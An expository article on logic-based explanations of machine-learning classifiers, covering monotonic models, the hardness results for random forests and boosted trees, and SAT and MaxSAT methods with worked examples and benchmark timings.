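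Some classifiers meet this condition for only one of the two answers. In one of their examples, a bank scores couples, giving points if at least one partner is above a minimum age and further points if at least one is below a maximum age. Raising a partner's age can add or remove points, so the score is not monotonic. It is submodular, a property related to diminishing returns. A computer can find the minimum of a submodular function in polynomial time but not, in general, the maximum. Approvals based on submodular scores are therefore tractable to explain, but rejections are not unless P = NP.

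The conjecture is more plausible if the explainer can only run the classifier. Blanc and colleagues proved that without monotonicity, the number of runs can grow as 2ᵏ. Their proof uses a classifier that returns "yes" only when k hidden features have one particular combination of values. Until the explainer tries that combination, every run returns "no" and reveals almost nothing about which features matter. With k = 30, finding it takes about a billion runs.

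These hard classifiers are themselves linear, and reversing the right features would make them monotonic. The explainer lacks only the information about which features to reverse. Knowing which way each feature pushes the prediction is therefore what makes black-box explanation fast, and the guarantee no longer holds if the user gets this wrong.

Even with black-box access, the method does not require full monotonicity. The two-point check works whenever every input between two inputs of the same class also has that class. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, used the proof assistant Coq to verify the algorithms for monotonic classifiers, then proved that the same algorithms also work for a larger family of "stable" classifiers. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) addresses the certified listing of explanations.

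Without an assumption such as monotonicity, a black-box guarantee can require a very large number of inputs. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (2026), Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, studied explanations based only on a sample of a classifier's answers. They proved that a set of features is certain to be sufficient only if the sample contains every input that agrees with the instance on those features. Leaving 20 yes/no features out of the explanation would thus require 1,048,576 sampled inputs, compared with two for a monotonic classifier.

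### Neural networks and images

Other groups have studied monotonicity in neural networks. For networks in general, deciding whether a sufficient set of at most a given size exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) concerns the same search for smallest explanations in monotonic networks.

Image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, treat each pixel as either visible or masked, and call a classifier monotonic if revealing more pixels never changes the class that the visible ones already produce. They found a small set of pixels from a photograph that was enough for the standard network ResNet50 to recognise a ladybug. Revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the answer to "adolescent newt", although the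 network classified the whole photograph as a ladybug.

Kelly and Chockler conclude that logic-based explanations are unsuitable for images because computing them effectively requires a monotonic or linear model. This is a fair description of the black-box method, but too strict as a general rule, because explanations can also be computed effectively for decision trees. Their alternative ranks pixels by an estimate of their causal influence and reveals them in that order until the model predicts the original class again. It takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50. It is fast because it tests the chosen pixels against a particular way of masking the rest, rather than against every possible image. Kelly and Chockler prove that if the explanation must hold for every image, it is equivalent to an AXp.

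## Why are tree ensembles hard to explain, and how do SAT and MaxSAT solvers manage it?

A computer can explain a single decision tree quickly by looking at its paths one at a time, but many popular models combine dozens or hundreds of trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different sample of the training data and votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. A boosted model builds its trees in sequence, each making up for errors of the earlier ones. These trees add positive or negative weights to the class scores, and the class with the highest total wins.

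Looking at the trees of an ensemble one at a time can give the wrong answer, because they share features. Take a forest of three trees over the yes/no features x₁, x₂ and x₃:

- Tree A votes 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both true, and otherwise 0.
- Tree B votes 1 if x₁ is false and x₃ is true, and otherwise 0.
- Tree C always votes 1.

Suppose x₂ and x₃ are fixed as true and x₁ is free. Tree A votes 0 if x₁ is false, and tree B votes 0 if x₁ is true. Each can vote 0, but no input makes both vote 0, so class 1 always wins. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, and a counterexample must be a combination that a single input can reach.

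### The hardness proof

The three trees compute the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)". In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) showed how to turn any "or of ands" formula like this one into a forest. They used this to prove that deciding whether a set of features is an AXp of a majority-vote forest is D^P-complete.

For a formula with n terms, the forest has one tree per term. Each of these trees tests its term's conditions one after another, votes 0 as soon as one fails, and votes 1 if they all hold. Another n − 1 trees always vote 1. If at least one term is true, class 1 gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes and wins. Otherwise, it gets only n − 1 and loses. The forest therefore predicts 1 exactly when the formula is true.

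An AXp for class 1 is then a minimal set of feature values that makes the formula true. When all three features in the example are true, the AXps are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. The first is one of the formula's terms, but the second combines parts of both terms. Researchers already knew that recognising such minimal sets is D^P-complete for "or of ands" formulas, so recognising an AXp is at least as hard for forests.

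We can infer from the same construction that finding an AXp for a forest is also hard. The theorem alone doesn't imply this, because it is about checking a proposed AXp, and some problems have solutions that are hard to check but easy to find. If we choose an input that makes one term true and find an AXp for the forest's prediction, that AXp is empty exactly when the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether a formula of this kind is always true is coNP-complete, so an algorithm that always found an AXp in polynomial time would imply that P = NP.

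Izza and colleagues extended the theorem to boosted trees in 2026. One can turn a majority-vote forest into a boosted model by making a copy of each tree for every class. A leaf in the copy for class c gets weight 1 if the original leaf votes for c, and 0 otherwise. Each class's score is then its vote count, so explaining boosted trees is at least as hard as explaining majority-vote forests.

### Asking a SAT solver for a counterexample

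Izza and Marques-Silva tested how hard it is to explain the forests people train in practice, since a worst-case proof doesn't show this. They wrote the sufficiency check as a SAT formula and ran the deletion loop with a solver.

A forest compares each numerical feature with a limited number of thresholds, so all values between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect. The formula therefore has one true/false variable for each such interval and doesn't need the exact values. Each path in a tree becomes a rule: if the path's conditions hold, the tree votes for the class at its end. Other clauses count the votes and require another class to win. If there are more than two classes, the solver also chooses which other class wins.

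The paper's example is a forest that predicts heart disease:

| Tree | Votes "disease" if the patient has |
|---|---|
| 1 | blocked arteries and chest pain |
| 2 | poor circulation and a weight above 75 |
| 3 | good circulation and blocked arteries, or poor circulation and chest pain |

One patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote "disease", so the forest predicts it. The loop first frees the arteries. Without blocked arteries, trees 1 and 2 both vote "no disease", so the solver finds a counterexample and the loop keeps the feature. It then frees circulation. Trees 1 and 3 still vote "disease" either way, so the solver proves that no counterexample exists and the loop drops circulation. Chest pain has to stay, since without it trees 1 and 2 would outvote tree 3. Weight affects only tree 2, so the loop drops it. The AXp is {blocked arteries,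 chest pain}.

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their program, RFxpl, on 32 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 8. On a dual-core laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three datasets, which had 10, 11 and 26 classes. RFxpl was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchor's average time was 14 times as long. Anchor did best on the datasets with 11 and 26 classes, where it was faster on about a third of the instances. As in the earlier comparisons, Anchor has no access to the trees.

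The AXps were quick to compute but long, averaging 36 of 60 features on a sonar dataset and 18 of 57 on the Spambase emails. The CXps that Izza and colleagues later computed for the same data were much shorter, averaging 7 and 4 features.

The 2021 method also did not work on the forests most people train. In scikit-learn, a standard Python library, each tree gives a probability for every class, and the forest averages them. Suppose two trees give class A a probability of 51% and a third gives it 0%. Class A wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is 34%. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore had to change scikit-learn's forests to majority voting before they could explain them.

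### From counting votes to maximising a score

Boosted trees add up real-valued weights, and a SAT formula that compares these sums can become very large. An earlier method used an SMT solver, which combines SAT solving with arithmetic, but was often slow. Ignatiev, Izza, Peter Stuckey and Marques-Silva replaced the comparison with an optimisation problem in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2022).

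The trees become hard clauses, much as in the SAT method, and the weights at the leaves become the weights of soft clauses. To test a set X of features for an instance with class c, a MaxSAT solver computes, for each rival class r,

max (score of r − score of c), over all inputs that agree with the instance on X.

If the maximum is negative for every rival, no input can change the class, so X is sufficient. If any maximum is zero or more, the input that reaches it counts as a counterexample. This test only checks sufficiency. The deletion loop then makes the result minimal.

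The paper's example is a model with two trees per class that identifies iris species from four measurements. The model classifies a flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2 as setosa. The table shows what happens when only petal length is fixed.

| Class | Score for this flower | Highest score with petal length fixed | Maximum difference from setosa |
|---|---|---|---|
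| setosa | 0.72284 | 0.72284 | – |
| versicolor | −0.40355 | 0.64125 | −0.08159 |
| virginica | −0.41645 | −0.41645 | −1.13929 |

Both of setosa's trees test only petal length, so setosa's score cannot change while petal length is fixed. Versicolor can gain more than a point if the sepals are narrower, but its score stays below setosa's. Petal length is therefore sufficient by itself. It is also necessary, because if it rises to 5 while the other measurements stay the same, setosa's score falls to −0.41527 and virginica's rises to 0.16249. So {petal length} is the only AXp.

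The deletion loop calls the solver many times on nearly the same problem, so the solver keeps the conflicts it has found and reuses those that still apply. It also stops as soon as it has determined whether the maximum is negative, without computing the exact value.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the methods on 21 datasets, using models with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4. They explained up to 200 instances per dataset on a dual-core laptop.

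| | MaxSAT | SMT | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 3.2 s | 16.7 s | 10.2 s |
| Longest time | 42 s | 1,482 s | 508 s |

The SMT solver was often quicker on easy problems. On a thyroid dataset, it was the fastest of the three for 80% of instances. MaxSAT's advantage was largest on hard problems. On the texture dataset, which has 11 classes, MaxSAT took 25 seconds on average, compared with 151 for SMT, even though its formula was far larger.

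Anchor was the fastest method for 48% of instances on spambase, 48% on texture and 56% on vowel. On average, it took less time than MaxSAT on spambase, about the same on vowel and twice as long on texture. MaxSAT, the exact method, is therefore not always faster, but each of its explanations took under a minute and came with a guarantee.

### Forests that average probabilities

The 2026 paper by Izza and colleagues extended the MaxSAT method to scikit-learn's forests. It makes one copy of each tree per class and sets each leaf's value to the probability that the leaf assigns to that class. The forest then has the same form as a boosted model, which the MaxSAT method can handle.

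They tested this on 31 datasets, with 50 trees per class and depths from 3 to 6. MaxSAT found every AXp within a minute. The SMT method was comparably fast on simple datasets, but it exceeded the five-minute limit on several instances with many classes or larger forests. In a separate test on boosted trees, they ran the solver with and without reusing its earlier work. Reuse made it faster on 98.6% of the instances, by a factor of 2.6 on average.

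They also looked for smallest CXps. This is a natural MaxSAT problem because one can require a rival class to win and have the solver keep as many features as possible at their current values. The table compares ordinary, subset-minimal CXps with smallest ones.

| Model | Average features, ordinary CXp | Average features, smallest CXp | Time, ordinary | Time, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote forests | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 s | 1.6 s |
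| Weighted forests | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.5 s | 18.1 s |
| Boosted trees | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 s | 4.3 s |

For boosted trees, the ordinary CXp was already as small as possible in 83% of cases. The extra time spent finding the smallest possible CXp mattered most for the few long explanations. About 7.5% of the ordinary CXps had five or more features, compared with only 0.7% of the smallest possible CXps.

The same kind of formula can test a whole forest for fairness. Izza and colleagues call a forest individually fair if changing only protected attributes, such as race or gender, never changes the class, so the unprotected features must be sufficient to determine the class for every possible input. Each test took less than half a second. A forest trained on German credit data passed, while forests for income, reoffending and promotion data failed, including one that was 100% accurate. These tests cover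 every combination of feature values, so a failure may involve a combination that no real person could have.

### Giving up minimality for speed

Gilles Audemard, Pierre Marquis and their co-authors have developed faster methods that may return more features than necessary. Izza and colleagues, whose own programs compete with these methods, describe two of them.

Audemard's group computes "majority reasons" for forests with yes/no features. A majority reason is a set of features that forces more than half of the trees, each taken separately, to vote for the predicted class. Such a set is always sufficient, but it can include features that an AXp would leave out. An example is the forest for "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₂)", built in the same way as before, with an input where both features are true. The formula simplifies to x₂, so {x₂} is an AXp. But fixing x₂ alone doesn't force either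 of the two trees that test features, so a majority reason needs x₁ as well.

For boosted trees, the group adds up the worst case of each tree, as one would for a linear classifier. This takes polynomial time and never wrongly declares a set of features sufficient. In the iris example it finds the AXp, because both of versicolor's trees reach their highest weights on the same narrow-sepalled flower. When the worst cases of different trees conflict, the method can keep unnecessary features, and at worst it returns all of them. Izza and colleagues recommend it as a first step before an exact method, where it typically saves a few seconds, and more on large datasets with thousands of yes/no features.

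Izza and colleagues did not run their programs against PyXAI, the software from Audemard's group, so their 2026 paper has no direct speed comparison between the two groups' software. They cite a 2025 study in which Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that PyXAI sometimes returned incorrect or redundant explanations. That finding is a reason for caution about PyXAI, but it comes from PyXAI's competitors.

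### Ranges instead of exact values

An AXp can be needlessly narrow when features are numerical. For example, an AXp in which a height of 1.82 m and a weight of 90 kg guarantee a prediction of disease risk doesn't cover someone who is 1.81 m tall. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), Izza, Ignatiev, Sasha Rubin, Marques-Silva and Stuckey replace each value with a range that still guarantees the class, such as a height from 1.80 to 2.50 m and a weight from 90 to 150 kg.

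One explanation can have many valid sets of ranges, so they look for the one that covers the largest share of all possible inputs. Suppose a classifier predicts high risk for anyone aged 60 or over who weighs 80 kg or more. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a person aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the most general explanation is "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150 kg". It covers a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, or about 23% of the input space.

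To find these ranges in a tree ensemble, one solver generates the largest candidate not yet ruled out, and another searches it for a counterexample. Each failed candidate adds a constraint on later ones. Because the candidates are generated from largest to smallest, the first one without a counterexample is the most general. Taking logarithms turns the product of the shares into a sum, which a MaxSAT solver can maximise.

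A large part of the input space may contain few real people. One can instead measure each range by the share of the training data that falls within it, though multiplying these shares still treats the features as independent.

### Larger models

Izza and colleagues recommend their methods for ensembles with up to about 100 trees per class, each up to six levels deep. Each extra level can double the number of paths in a tree, and they expect the formulas to become unmanageable at depths of about 8 to 10. On their datasets, larger ensembles would not have been more accurate.

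Images need larger models, but Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) write in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that existing methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous. They trained seven boosted models, each with about 10,000 to 15,000 distinct paths, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. On a laptop with an Apple M4 processor, the MaxSAT method averaged 3,773 seconds per image and failed to explain some images within two hours.

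They therefore turned to rule ensembles. Each rule adds a weight to a class if all the rule's conditions hold, like a single path in a tree. The person training the model chooses the number of rules, and longer rules don't increase it. On 21 tabular datasets, the rule ensembles averaged 130 distinct rules, while the boosted trees averaged 401 distinct paths. Their average accuracy was almost the same (93.1% for the rules and 93.3% for the trees). The average time per explanation fell from 0.72 to 0.09 seconds.

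Hu and colleagues also rounded the weights to one or two decimal places. Multiplying them by 10 or 100 then gives small whole numbers, and an ordinary SAT solver can compare their sums. On the tabular data, this cut the average time to 0.02 seconds or less.

On MNIST, rounding helped far more than switching to rules. The table compares a boosted model of 20 trees per class with an ensemble of 1,500 rules per class.

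| Model | Weights | Test accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | exact | 95.7% | 3,025 s |
| Boosted trees | one decimal place | 95.7% | 39 s |
| Rules | exact | 95.6% | 4,262 s |
| Rules | two decimal places | 95.6% | 568 s |
| Rules | one decimal place | 93.3% | 26 s |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that rules with one decimal place were the fastest to explain, but these rules lost more than two percentage points of accuracy. The trees lost almost none when rounded in the same way, and all seven rounded tree models had lower average explanation times than the fastest rule ensemble with two decimal places. Rounding the trees is therefore the better choice on this dataset for someone who wants to keep the accuracy. The guarantee then applies only to the rounded model, so that model must also make the predictions.
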